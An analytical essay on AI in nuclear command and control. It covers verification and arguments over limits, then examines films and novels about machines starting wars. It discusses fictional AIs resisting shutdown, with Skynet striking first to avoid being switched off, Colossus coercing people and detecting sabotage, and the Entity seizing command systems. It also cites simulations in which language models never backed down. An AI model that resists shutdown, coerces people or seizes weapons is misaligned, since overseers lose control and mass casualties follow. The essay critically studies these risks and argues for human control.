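- **Deployments.** Satellites and patrols can often see where unmanned ships operate, and whether they stay close to a rival's missile submarines.
- **Exercises.** Observers could time how long officers take to approve targets, and see whether they ever reject what the software recommends.

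None of this proves what would happen in a war. A government could stage an exercise to mislead observers, or abandon its procedures once fighting started. But officers who have practised for years with a person making the decision cannot switch to full automation as easily as a programmer can change a setting, and observers might notice if their training changed.

Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies develop much of the technology and that it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They think it may be too early for formal AI arms control and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime.

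### The case against limits

The most common objection to limits is that they would give up an advantage. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Some also argue that using more AI could improve safety. Ford believes that a president under attack would have only a few prepared nuclear options, and little chance to change them in a few minutes. AI could help the president remove a target near a city, for example, and estimate how many lives that would save. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants planners to use models that predict an enemy's response. In his hypothetical example, a model estimates a 12 per cent chance that a conventional American strike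 on a Chinese naval base would lead to a nuclear reply, most likely against Guam. He thinks it would be irresponsible not to use such a model if it predicted better than people do.

That condition would be very hard to test because there is no record of how China responds to attacks on its naval bases, so a figure of 12 per cent could be mistaken for a measurement when it was closer to a guess. But Peters and Ford both want people to keep the decision to start a nuclear war, so their proposals are arguments against a broad ban on AI advice, not against the promises governments have made.

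Ford questions those promises in one extreme case. He thinks that once an all-out nuclear war had begun, there might be some logic in letting AI find and destroy the enemy's remaining weapons without human approval, since speed would then matter most. But a government would have to build such a system in peacetime, and its rival could not be sure that the government would save a fast, automated counterforce weapon for a war already under way. That uncertainty would make the rival more willing to strike first.

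The other main objection to a ban on automatic nuclear launch is that an enemy could cheat. Cheating would bring little benefit beyond reassuring an insecure leader, because using a secret launch system to threaten anyone would reveal the violation.

Secret cheating is a much more serious problem for conventional weapons, where an unexpected gain in speed could win a battle. If a state kept an approval step in all its ship defences while its rival secretly removed its own, the first state might lose ships. This is a good reason not to rely on limits that exist only in software. Rules about behaviour are safer because the other side can see violations. For example, if a navy agreed to keep its unmanned boats at least five kilometres from foreign warships, the other side's radar would show any breach.

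## Fiction in which machines carry out their orders

In the Cold War stories *Fail-Safe*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *WarGames*, machines bring on a nuclear crisis without wanting anything. Such stories are useful for testing the theory because writers have to decide who gave each order and what everyone knew at the time. A plot is not evidence that something would happen, because its writers chose the outcome.

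### Proving that an attack was an accident

*Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that Sidney Lumet filmed in 1964, opens as American radar detects an unknown aircraft and bombers fly to holding points outside Soviet airspace. The aircraft turns out to be an airliner, but a fault in the command equipment sends one group of bombers the order to attack Moscow.

The title *Fail-Safe* refers to a real principle. A bomber that received no order at its holding point had to turn back, so a radio failure would stop an attack instead of starting one. The rule did not protect against a false order. Once the crews in the story accept one, they will attack unless someone stops them. Soviet jamming at first blocks any recall. When it ends, the crews ignore the president's voice because they were trained to treat voice messages at that stage as a possible enemy trick.

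That rule is reasonable, since otherwise the Soviet Union could call off a real attack by imitating the president. A secret recall code would have been safer than a voice. An enemy would have about a 1 in 309 million chance of guessing a six-letter code on the first try.

This is accidental escalation, and the president has to convince the Soviet premier that the attack is an accident. Saying so doesn't help much, because a government that had planned the attack would say the same. So he has American officers tell the Soviet air defences how to shoot the bombers down, which gives away military secrets. A Soviet commander distrusts their advice to ignore a decoy and sends his fighters after it, and a bomber gets through to Moscow. The president then has an American bomber destroy New York, as he had promised the premier.

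One of his advisers, a professor, had wanted an all-out attack on the Soviet Union. The B/A rule could support him. Suppose, as before, that being struck first does 100 units of harm and striking first does 80, and that losing Moscow would make Soviet retaliation 90 per cent likely. The expected harm from waiting is then 90, so attacking looks better. But the rule considers only those two choices. If sacrificing New York did 15 units of harm and reduced the chance of retaliation to 10 per cent, the expected harm would be 25.

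Destroying New York does less to prove that the attack was an accident. Soviet leaders already had good evidence of that, because a few bombers could not disarm the Soviet Union and the Americans had helped to shoot them down. The sacrifice mainly makes the two countries' losses equal, which might help the premier restrain generals who want revenge.

In *Fail-Safe*, the American government uses automation so that its bombers can respond quickly. The crews cannot tell that their order is false, and Soviet leaders cannot be sure what Washington intends. The most useful safeguard would have been a recall code that still worked after the bombers left their holding point, or a requirement for a second order through a separate channel before any attack. The telephone line between the leaders does not save Moscow or New York, though it probably prevents a wider war. Washington and Moscow set up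 a real hotline, using teleprinters, in 1963.

The fault is the least convincing part of the plot. The faulty chip of 1980 produced only a warning, which officers could reject, not an order to attack.

### A deterrent that nobody has announced

In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deluded American general, Jack D. Ripper, orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. He can do this under a plan that lets a subordinate retaliate if an attack has destroyed Washington, a form of pre-delegation. The president then learns that the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine. If a nuclear weapon explodes on Soviet territory, the machine will automatically set off buried bombs whose fallout will kill nearly everyone on Earth.

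The strategist Herman Kahn had described such a device a few years earlier and rejected it because nobody could control it. The film's machine fails more than one of the conditions for a believable automatic threat:

| Condition | In the film |
|---|---|
| The enemy knows about the device | Not met. The Soviet premier was going to announce it the following Monday. |
| The enemy doubts that the owner would switch it off | Easily met, had anyone known. Any attempt to disarm the machine sets it off. |
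| The enemy can still comply, and the device can recognise this | Not met. The president tries to recall the bombers, but one has a damaged radio, and the machine cannot tell a stray bomber from a war. |
| The enemy has not made a similar commitment | Partly met. The president has made none, but Ripper attacked in order to force him into a full-scale war. |

Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, points out that a secret doomsday machine is useless as a deterrent. But announcing the machine might not have saved anyone, because the president already wanted peace and Ripper, who believes that fluoridated water is a communist plot, might have attacked anyway.

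An announcement could have helped indirectly, by giving the president a strong reason to cancel the plan that Ripper used. If the chance of an unauthorised attack were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance over 50 years would be about 5 per cent, even with a machine that deterred every government. The machine would turn an attack that might have destroyed a few cities into one that killed almost everyone.

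Schwartz and Horowitz argue that nuclear threats are hard to believe partly because of fear of retaliation and the norm against using nuclear weapons. Neither would restrain a doomsday machine, but both might lead a person to hold back after a single explosion and ask what had happened. On most accounts, the officers in Perimeter's bunker could have held back in this way.

The Soviet ambassador explains that his government chose the machine because it feared the Americans were building one and because the machine was much cheaper than the arms race. The Americans did not know that the machine existed, and the machine had no information about whether an attack was authorised. Ripper alone knows the three-letter recall code, and the president's advisers say that trying all of the more than 17,000 combinations would take two and a half days. A human decision between the sensors and the bombs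 would have helped, as would a copy of the recall code in Washington or a rule requiring a second officer to approve Ripper's order.

### A computer that cannot tell a game from a war

John Badham's *WarGames* (1983) opens with an unannounced drill. American missile officers receive what they think is a real launch order, and 22 per cent of the crews do not launch. Officials respond by replacing the officers with a computer that controls the missiles.

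The drill was a poor reason for doing so. The United States had roughly 1,000 missiles in silos at the time, so a refusal rate of 22 per cent would still leave about 780 to launch. It also had missile submarines at sea, so an enemy would have little reason to think it could escape retaliation. The refusals would also do little to prevent a mistaken war, because 780 missiles would be enough to start one. Doubt matters more among the few people who judge a warning before anyone orders a launch, as Petrov did.

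There was some real pressure to automate. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, one of the film's makers recalls General James Hartinger telling them that the Defense Department wanted to take people out of the loop. Hartinger commanded NORAD, the American and Canadian air and missile warning organisation, at the time. This is one person's memory of a conversation decades earlier, so it is weak evidence of official policy.

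In the film, a teenager named David Lightman connects to the military computer by telephone, thinking it belongs to a games company, and chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer's simulated missiles appear on NORAD's screens as though they were real. After Lightman stops playing, the computer continues the game, inventing Soviet bombers and submarines and pushing American forces towards war. A war started this way would be catalytic, although Lightman does not intend to provoke one.

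The false data are the most realistic part of the story. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into NORAD's live warning system and showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

The film's computer uses the same program to play games and to run a war, and has no information to distinguish them. Keeping training software away from live displays would have prevented the false alarm, and keeping the computer away from the launch controls would have limited the consequences. When the computer shows a massive Soviet attack, its designer, Stephen Falken, persuades the general in command to wait and call some of the bases the missiles should have hit. People at the bases answer, which proves the attack is false. The general can wait for the answers because the United States has a second-strike capability.

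### Why learning that nobody wins is not enough

The computer then searches for the launch codes so it can fire the missiles itself. Lightman and Falken stop it by having it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that neither player can win if both play well. It then simulates one nuclear war after another, finds no winner, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play".

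Knowing that a nuclear war cannot be won is a weak safeguard, because it removes a government's hope of gaining from one but not its fear of being hit first. A government that refuses to start a nuclear war may be attacked anyway, and under the B/A rule, a government that expects to lose either way may still prefer to strike first.

The lesson also depends on how designers define winning. The film's computer finds no winner in a war that destroys both countries, but a program that counted surviving warheads could find many in the same simulations. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), named after the computer's best-known line, reports that language models never chose to give ground in simulated crises, even after reminders of how devastating nuclear war would be. The scoring rewarded escalation, but the result still suggests that knowing the consequences may not be enough to make a model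 back down.

Even if a computer learned the right lesson, it would need to learn it before anyone connected it to the missiles. In the film, the computer learns it just before launching them, when any delay would have been fatal.

### From Camp David to a presidential directive

*WarGames* may have influenced American policy on computer security. *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (White House, 1983) records that Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened in American cinemas.

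The Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991) describes a White House meeting with Democratic congressmen "two days later", at which Reagan put aside his cue cards on arms control and retold the film's plot. "I don't understand these computers very well, but this young man obviously did," he said. The official diary lists no arms-control meeting with members of Congress on 6 June, but it lists two on 7 June and one on 8 June, so the newspaper's date is probably slightly wrong.

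According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan retold the plot and then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a break-in was really possible. Vessey returned a week later and said, "the problem is much worse than you think." Kaplan writes that Reagan's question led to a series of memos and studies and, 15 months later, to a classified directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

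The evidence that Reagan asked Vessey the question is weaker than the evidence that he saw the film. The 1991 account describes Reagan retelling the plot but does not mention the question. MEL Magazine dates the question to 8 June. In his diary for that day, Reagan noted that the Joint Chiefs attended his Rose Garden announcement, so Vessey may well have been at the White House. But Reagan did not mention the question or the film.

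His silence proves little, since a diary leaves out most of a president's conversations. Someone who watched hundreds of films with Reagan wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that *WarGames* was the only one they knew to have affected his thinking as president. The silence makes that claim harder to accept, and so does a diary entry from October 1983, in which Reagan wrote that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had "left me greatly depressed".

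The directive began as a rewrite of a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. Ken de Graffenreid, a National Security Council official, had assembled a small group to do the work, according to a routing sheet of 7 September 1983 attached to a draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after the June meetings. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, prepared the draft. According to the routing sheet, the addition of computers significantly changed the directive's scope.

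A CIA comparison confirms that the 1977 directive had not specifically addressed computers. In it, the CIA also objected that the NSA had not shown expertise in securing them. The timing and the addition of computers fit Kaplan's account, but neither document mentions the film or Reagan's question.

Officials had other reasons to act. In the summer of 1983, news emerged that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. A House subcommittee issued a report on computer security in April 1984, five months before Reagan signed NSDD-145, according to testimony by the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. The government had also been monitoring weaknesses in its own and other countries' computers for decades, according to MIT Technology Review's (2016) description of Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. The film therefore probably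 drew the president's attention to a problem that specialists already knew about. The available evidence does not show that the film was necessary for the directive.

According to an extract from the book published by Barnes & Noble, NSDD-145 put the NSA in charge of securing all computer servers and networks in the United States, which many people thought went too far. In 1987 Congress gave responsibility for the security of most unclassified government computers to a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards.

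Any influence *WarGames* had was on computer security, not on human control of nuclear weapons. An undated White House draft of the directive covers interception, electronic break-ins and foreign spying, but does not mention nuclear launch or its automation. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, published 39 years after the film, promised to keep a human in the loop. Former White House official Pranay Vaddi said on ChinaTalk that it was probably the first official American strategy document to address AI's role in nuclear decisions in some detail.

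## Fiction in which machines turn on people

In some stories, machines kill or rule the people who built them, unlike the machines in *Fail-Safe*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *WarGames*, which are not hostile to their owners. Stories about hostile machines differ in the machine's goal, how it gets its weapons, and which human choice made the war possible.

### Weapons that design their successors

*Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) is set during a long war between the Soviet Union and an American-led United Nations force. Soviet attacks have wrecked most of North America, and the surviving governments have moved to the Moon. Soviet troops have almost won when the UN side deploys "claws", small robots with spinning blades that hunt anything warm. Automatic underground factories build the claws and are too dangerous for people to approach. UN soldiers wear wristbands whose radiation disables nearby claws.

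The factories then start producing models that no person designed, which look like a wounded soldier, a boy with a teddy bear or a young woman. Soldiers let them into bunkers out of pity, and the robots kill everyone inside. The robots' lead lining blocks the wristbands' radiation, so UN soldiers are no safer than Russians.

The robots in the story turn on people without rebelling. One character explains that the new models are still "doing what they were designed to do", which is to find life and kill it. The UN side relied on wristbands to protect its soldiers and did not make sparing them part of the robots' task. A factory could have added lead lining to protect the robots from fallout, rather than to let them attack its owners. The state's military campaign becomes an attack by machines on everyone without anyone deciding on the change.

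The UN side decided to let factories redesign weapons without supervision. Two of its soldiers defend the claws in almost the same words, saying that if their side had not invented them, the Russians would have. People who favour racing to build advanced AI often reason this way, and in the story the claws do save the UN side from defeat. But the argument only justifies having claws, not letting factories redesign them without supervision, since earlier models had already turned the war around.

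The claws also nearly destroy the chance of peace, because they kill everyone who approaches, which makes it hard even to surrender. When the Russians discover the new models, they send a runner to ask for talks. UN soldiers watch him approach, let the claws kill him, and then take the message from his hand.

The factories are the least believable part of the story. They once made atomic missiles and now run without people, but real factories would also need mines, power stations and chip plants. The machines still face the problems of strategy, and in the last lines a UN officer realises that one type of robot carries a bomb for destroying the other types.

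### A computer that rules by threat

*Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, became a film by Joseph Sargent in 1970. The United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear weapons and seals it inside the Rocky Mountains, where nobody can tamper with it. Colossus detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The president agrees, hoping to learn what Guardian can do.

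When the two governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The governments then restore the link. In the film, the computer Colossus stops the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. In the novel, the computers destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

Colossus tries to end war by threatening people rather than exterminating them. It meets all the conditions for a believable automatic threat that the machine in *Dr. Strangelove* failed to meet. Leaders know about it and cannot switch it off. They can comply by restoring the link, and they have made no opposing commitment. The sealed mountain that protects Colossus from Soviet saboteurs also keeps the Americans out.

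A government can also lose more to a series of small demands than it would have given up all at once. Suppose it loses 5 by accepting each demand, while refusing brings a 90 per cent chance of an attack that would cause a loss of 100. Accepting always looks better, because 5 is less than the expected loss of 90. After 20 demands, however, the government has lost 100, which is more than the expected loss from refusing the first.

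Ruling by threat also suits Colossus because it needs human workers. It has programmers shot for sabotage, names their replacements, and orders the construction of a larger computer complex (on Crete in the film, on the Isle of Wight in the novel). If it killed everyone, nobody could build the complex or service its missiles. Scientists try to exploit that dependence by secretly disabling the missiles during maintenance, but Colossus notices. In the film, it detonates two missiles where they stand and kills thousands.

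The first step is the least plausible, because leaders have strong reasons not to give up control of their most destructive weapons for good. Even the American system proposed by Lowther and McGiffin would let the president choose between manual and automatic modes. The alliance between the two computers is more plausible, since AIs might be able to inspect each other's workings before trusting each other.

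### Why Skynet fires at Russia

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that Skynet, a computer in charge of American defences, decided that all people were a threat and started a nuclear war. The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), gives more of the history. The company Cyberdyne fits its computers to American bombers, which then fly without crews and perform perfectly. Congress funds Skynet, which takes over strategic defence on 4 August 1997. On 29 August it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian reply to kill its enemies in the United States.

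The attempted shutdown gives Skynet a reason to strike first, because it expects to be gone at the next step. In the version of Saklakov's model in which an attack can fail, with the numbers used earlier, an AI in that position would attack if its chance of success were above about 11 per cent.

Skynet also starts a catalytic war by firing American missiles at Russia. The provoker in such a war normally has to deceive somebody, but these missiles are real. Russian officers who checked their satellites against their radars would find that both showed an attack.

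Russia's second-strike capability normally helps protect it, because the prospect of retaliation would restrain an American president. Skynet wants Russia to retaliate, so a stronger Russian deterrent would make Skynet more willing to fire, because retaliation would be more certain.

The operators' mistake was trying to shut Skynet down while it still controlled the missiles. Cutting its connection to the launch system first would have been safer, although Skynet might have treated that as the start of a shutdown. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), officials make a different mistake when they use Skynet to remove a computer virus from military networks, not knowing that the virus is Skynet. By the time the heroes look for a central computer to destroy, the program is running on thousands of machines around the world.

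Skynet would have great difficulty surviving its own war. Its attack comes 25 days after it goes online, and the Russian missiles would wreck the power grid and kill the technicians it depends on. In the first film, Skynet forces captured survivors to work for it, which partly solves this problem, but it would have to keep running long enough to capture them.

*Terminator 2* suggests that people can prevent the war by destroying a scientist's research. In *Terminator vs. Terminator* (1995), Paul Brians, a literary scholar who studied nuclear war in fiction, calls it a film cliché that removing one crucial scientist can save the world. He points out that the Soviet Union soon built its own atomic bomb. Later films in the series reach a similar conclusion. In *Terminator 3*, the heroes have only delayed the war. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), Skynet never comes into being, but an AI built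 for cyberwarfare turns on people instead. Stopping one developer does little if others have the same reasons to build the system.

### A president under pressure to strike first

In Christopher McQuarrie's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity takes over the world's nuclear command systems one after another. Members of a doomsday cult help it, and one of them has joined the crew of an American submarine. With three days left before the Entity controls every arsenal, the American president, Erika Sloane, has to decide whether to order a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

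The Entity has no capital or missile bases of its own, so a strike could reduce the danger only by destroying weapons that belong to other governments, which have not chosen to attack anyone. Sloane would also have to strike soon, because she will lose control of her own missiles if she waits too long.

The B/A rule shows why she might be tempted to strike first. Suppose that being struck first means a loss of 100, that striking first means a loss of 80, and that she is 95 per cent sure the Entity will fire once it has every arsenal. Waiting then has an expected loss of 95, so under the rule she should strike. But the agent Ethan Hunt has a plan to trap the Entity. She should wait if the plan has a 30 per cent chance of working, which lowers the expected loss from waiting to about 67, but strike if it has a 10 per cent chance, which lowers it only to about 86. The break-even chance is about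 16 per cent.

Sloane refuses to strike, and Hunt's team traps the Entity just before it launches. The happy ending does not prove that she was right, since a reckless decision can turn out well. Her choice also depends on a figure that nobody could estimate well in three days.

American agents almost ruin the plan by arriving to seize the Entity for their own government. Governments in a race for AI might well behave like this, because each would be tempted by a program that can take over any country's weapons and afraid of a rival having it.

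The takeover is much harder to believe. If the Entity had a 90 per cent chance of breaking into each of nine countries' command systems, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed in all nine only 39 per cent of the time. Once one country had lost control of its weapons, the others could disconnect theirs and rely on human crews, though some might then have to let commanders fire without orders from the capital. But the Entity could cause a catastrophe without taking all nine arsenals, since the American or Russian arsenal alone could kill hundreds of millions of people.

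The Entity plans to survive a war by retreating to a digital bunker in South Africa, though its reason for wanting a war is less clear. The bunker could protect the Entity's data, but the computers would still need electricity and spare parts.

| Work | Who decides | Why the machine attacks | How it gets weapons | Plausible in theory | Doubtful in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Second Variety* | Automatic factories, within a task people set | Its task is to kill anything warm | It makes them | A new design can defeat an old safeguard | Factories that need no people |
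| *Colossus* | Two linked computers | To impose peace under its own rule | Governments hand them over | Threats work when nobody can withdraw them | Leaders giving up control for good |
| *Terminator* films | Skynet | To avoid shutdown | The United States puts it in charge | Expecting shutdown is a reason to strike first | Surviving the war it starts |
| *The Final Reckoning* | The Entity, while a president considers striking first | Unclear | It breaks into command systems | Fear of losing control tempts leaders to strike | Breaking into every country's systems |

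### What the stories leave out

In *Colossus*, a single decision puts the computer in control. Armed forces are more likely to hand over control in small steps, each for a good reason, as when Maven grew from searching drone footage to ranking targets. *Terminator 2* comes closer to this when the uncrewed bombers' perfect record helps win support for Skynet. A good record on one task is weak evidence that a system can handle a harder one, but officials would find it hard to argue against such a record.

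Film audiences also know that Colossus fired the missile and that Skynet started the war. A real government that appeared to be under attack might have only minutes to decide whether the cause was a rogue AI, an enemy pretending to be one, or a fault in its own sensors.

*Second Variety* handles this uncertainty better than the films do. Major Hendricks, the UN officer, meets two soldiers and a woman named Tasso in a Russian cellar. Metal plates from destroyed robots carry the numbers I and III, so the group assumes it has one more type to find. One soldier, Klaus, kills the other, claiming he is a robot, but the body is human. Tasso later shoots Klaus, and gears fly out. Hendricks concludes that Klaus was the missing second type, trusts Tasso, and gives her a rocket and the signal for reaching the Moon base. He then finds the number IV on Klaus's remains and sees several identical Tassos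 walking towards him.

Hendricks mistakenly treated a list of known threats as complete. All his evidence was real, and finding a robot made him more confident in the wrong conclusion. Designers of warning software could make the same mistake if they trained it to sort every signal into a few familiar categories.

The most important omission from this fiction is a war in which no machine wants anything, like the imaginary naval clash between North and South over a fishing net. *WarGames* comes close, but even its computer wants to win. A war without a villain to defeat would make a poor thriller, and switching off one ship's computer might leave its crew defenceless while the other side kept firing.

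### Arguments over the Skynet image

Skynet has become shorthand for an AI that starts a war. Panda and Reddie use the name to mock headlines about Payne's simulated crises, asking "who doesn't love a little Skynet fear with their morning coffee?" They object to commentators who took such games as proof that AI in military decision systems would create dangerous new routes to escalation. They also object to those who took the games as a sign that AI could replace human players and make war-gaming cheap.

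There is a good argument that the image of Skynet draws attention away from nearer risks. Skynet is a single machine that detects attacks, decides how to respond and fires. Real armed forces divide these jobs among many systems and people, and AI is entering some jobs much faster than others. Someone worried about Skynet might be satisfied by a promise that a person will always make the final decision, without asking which software tells that person an attack is under way. The deaths of pupils in Minab are also a reminder that an outdated database can lead to deaths without any hostile machine.

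The image of Skynet could also make people reject useful AI. On ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire complained that people sometimes describe the American position as a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command systems, which he called "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to help greatly with early warning and wants the restriction to apply to decisions to use nuclear weapons. He did not blame films for the confusion, but anyone who pictures the whole system that way could easily make the same mistake.

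The image was still useful because it gave people a way to think about losing control of a weapon long before any computer could have run a war. It also contains a serious idea, that trying to switch off a capable machine might provoke it. When Pranay Vaddi traced the history of AI and nuclear weapons on the same programme, he mentioned *Terminator 2* and *WarGames* alongside the Soviet Perimeter system, so the films at least give specialists a shared example.

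The films' influence on policy is much harder to establish. Thirty years after *Terminator 2* came out, McGuire suggested a pledge against letting AI make nuclear decisions, and the idea puzzled Defense Department officials. He recalled that few people in policy circles then took the risk seriously. The films may even have made the danger easier to dismiss as science fiction.

Brians worried instead that such stories make people fatalistic. He argued that *The Terminator* treats nuclear war as certain, so its characters can only prepare for what follows. People who believe a war is inevitable have no reason to try to stop it. He preferred *Terminator 2* because its characters try to prevent the war. Cameron said in an interview that he wanted to make audiences think about nuclear war and to "sugar-coat it with a big epic action thriller".

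Audiences probably did not take the warning as he intended. When Brians saw the first film in 1984, the mostly young audience cheered for the Terminator, the machine sent to ensure humanity's defeat. A reviewer for the Village Voice described a similar reaction. But two cinema audiences are a small sample, and people can cheer for an entertaining villain without wanting him to win. A better test would randomly assign people to watch either the film or an unrelated one, then ask both groups about military AI weeks later. The questions would need to cover warning software and target lists as well as killer robots, because a film could make people more afraid of Skynet without making them more careful about the systems that armed forces are buying.
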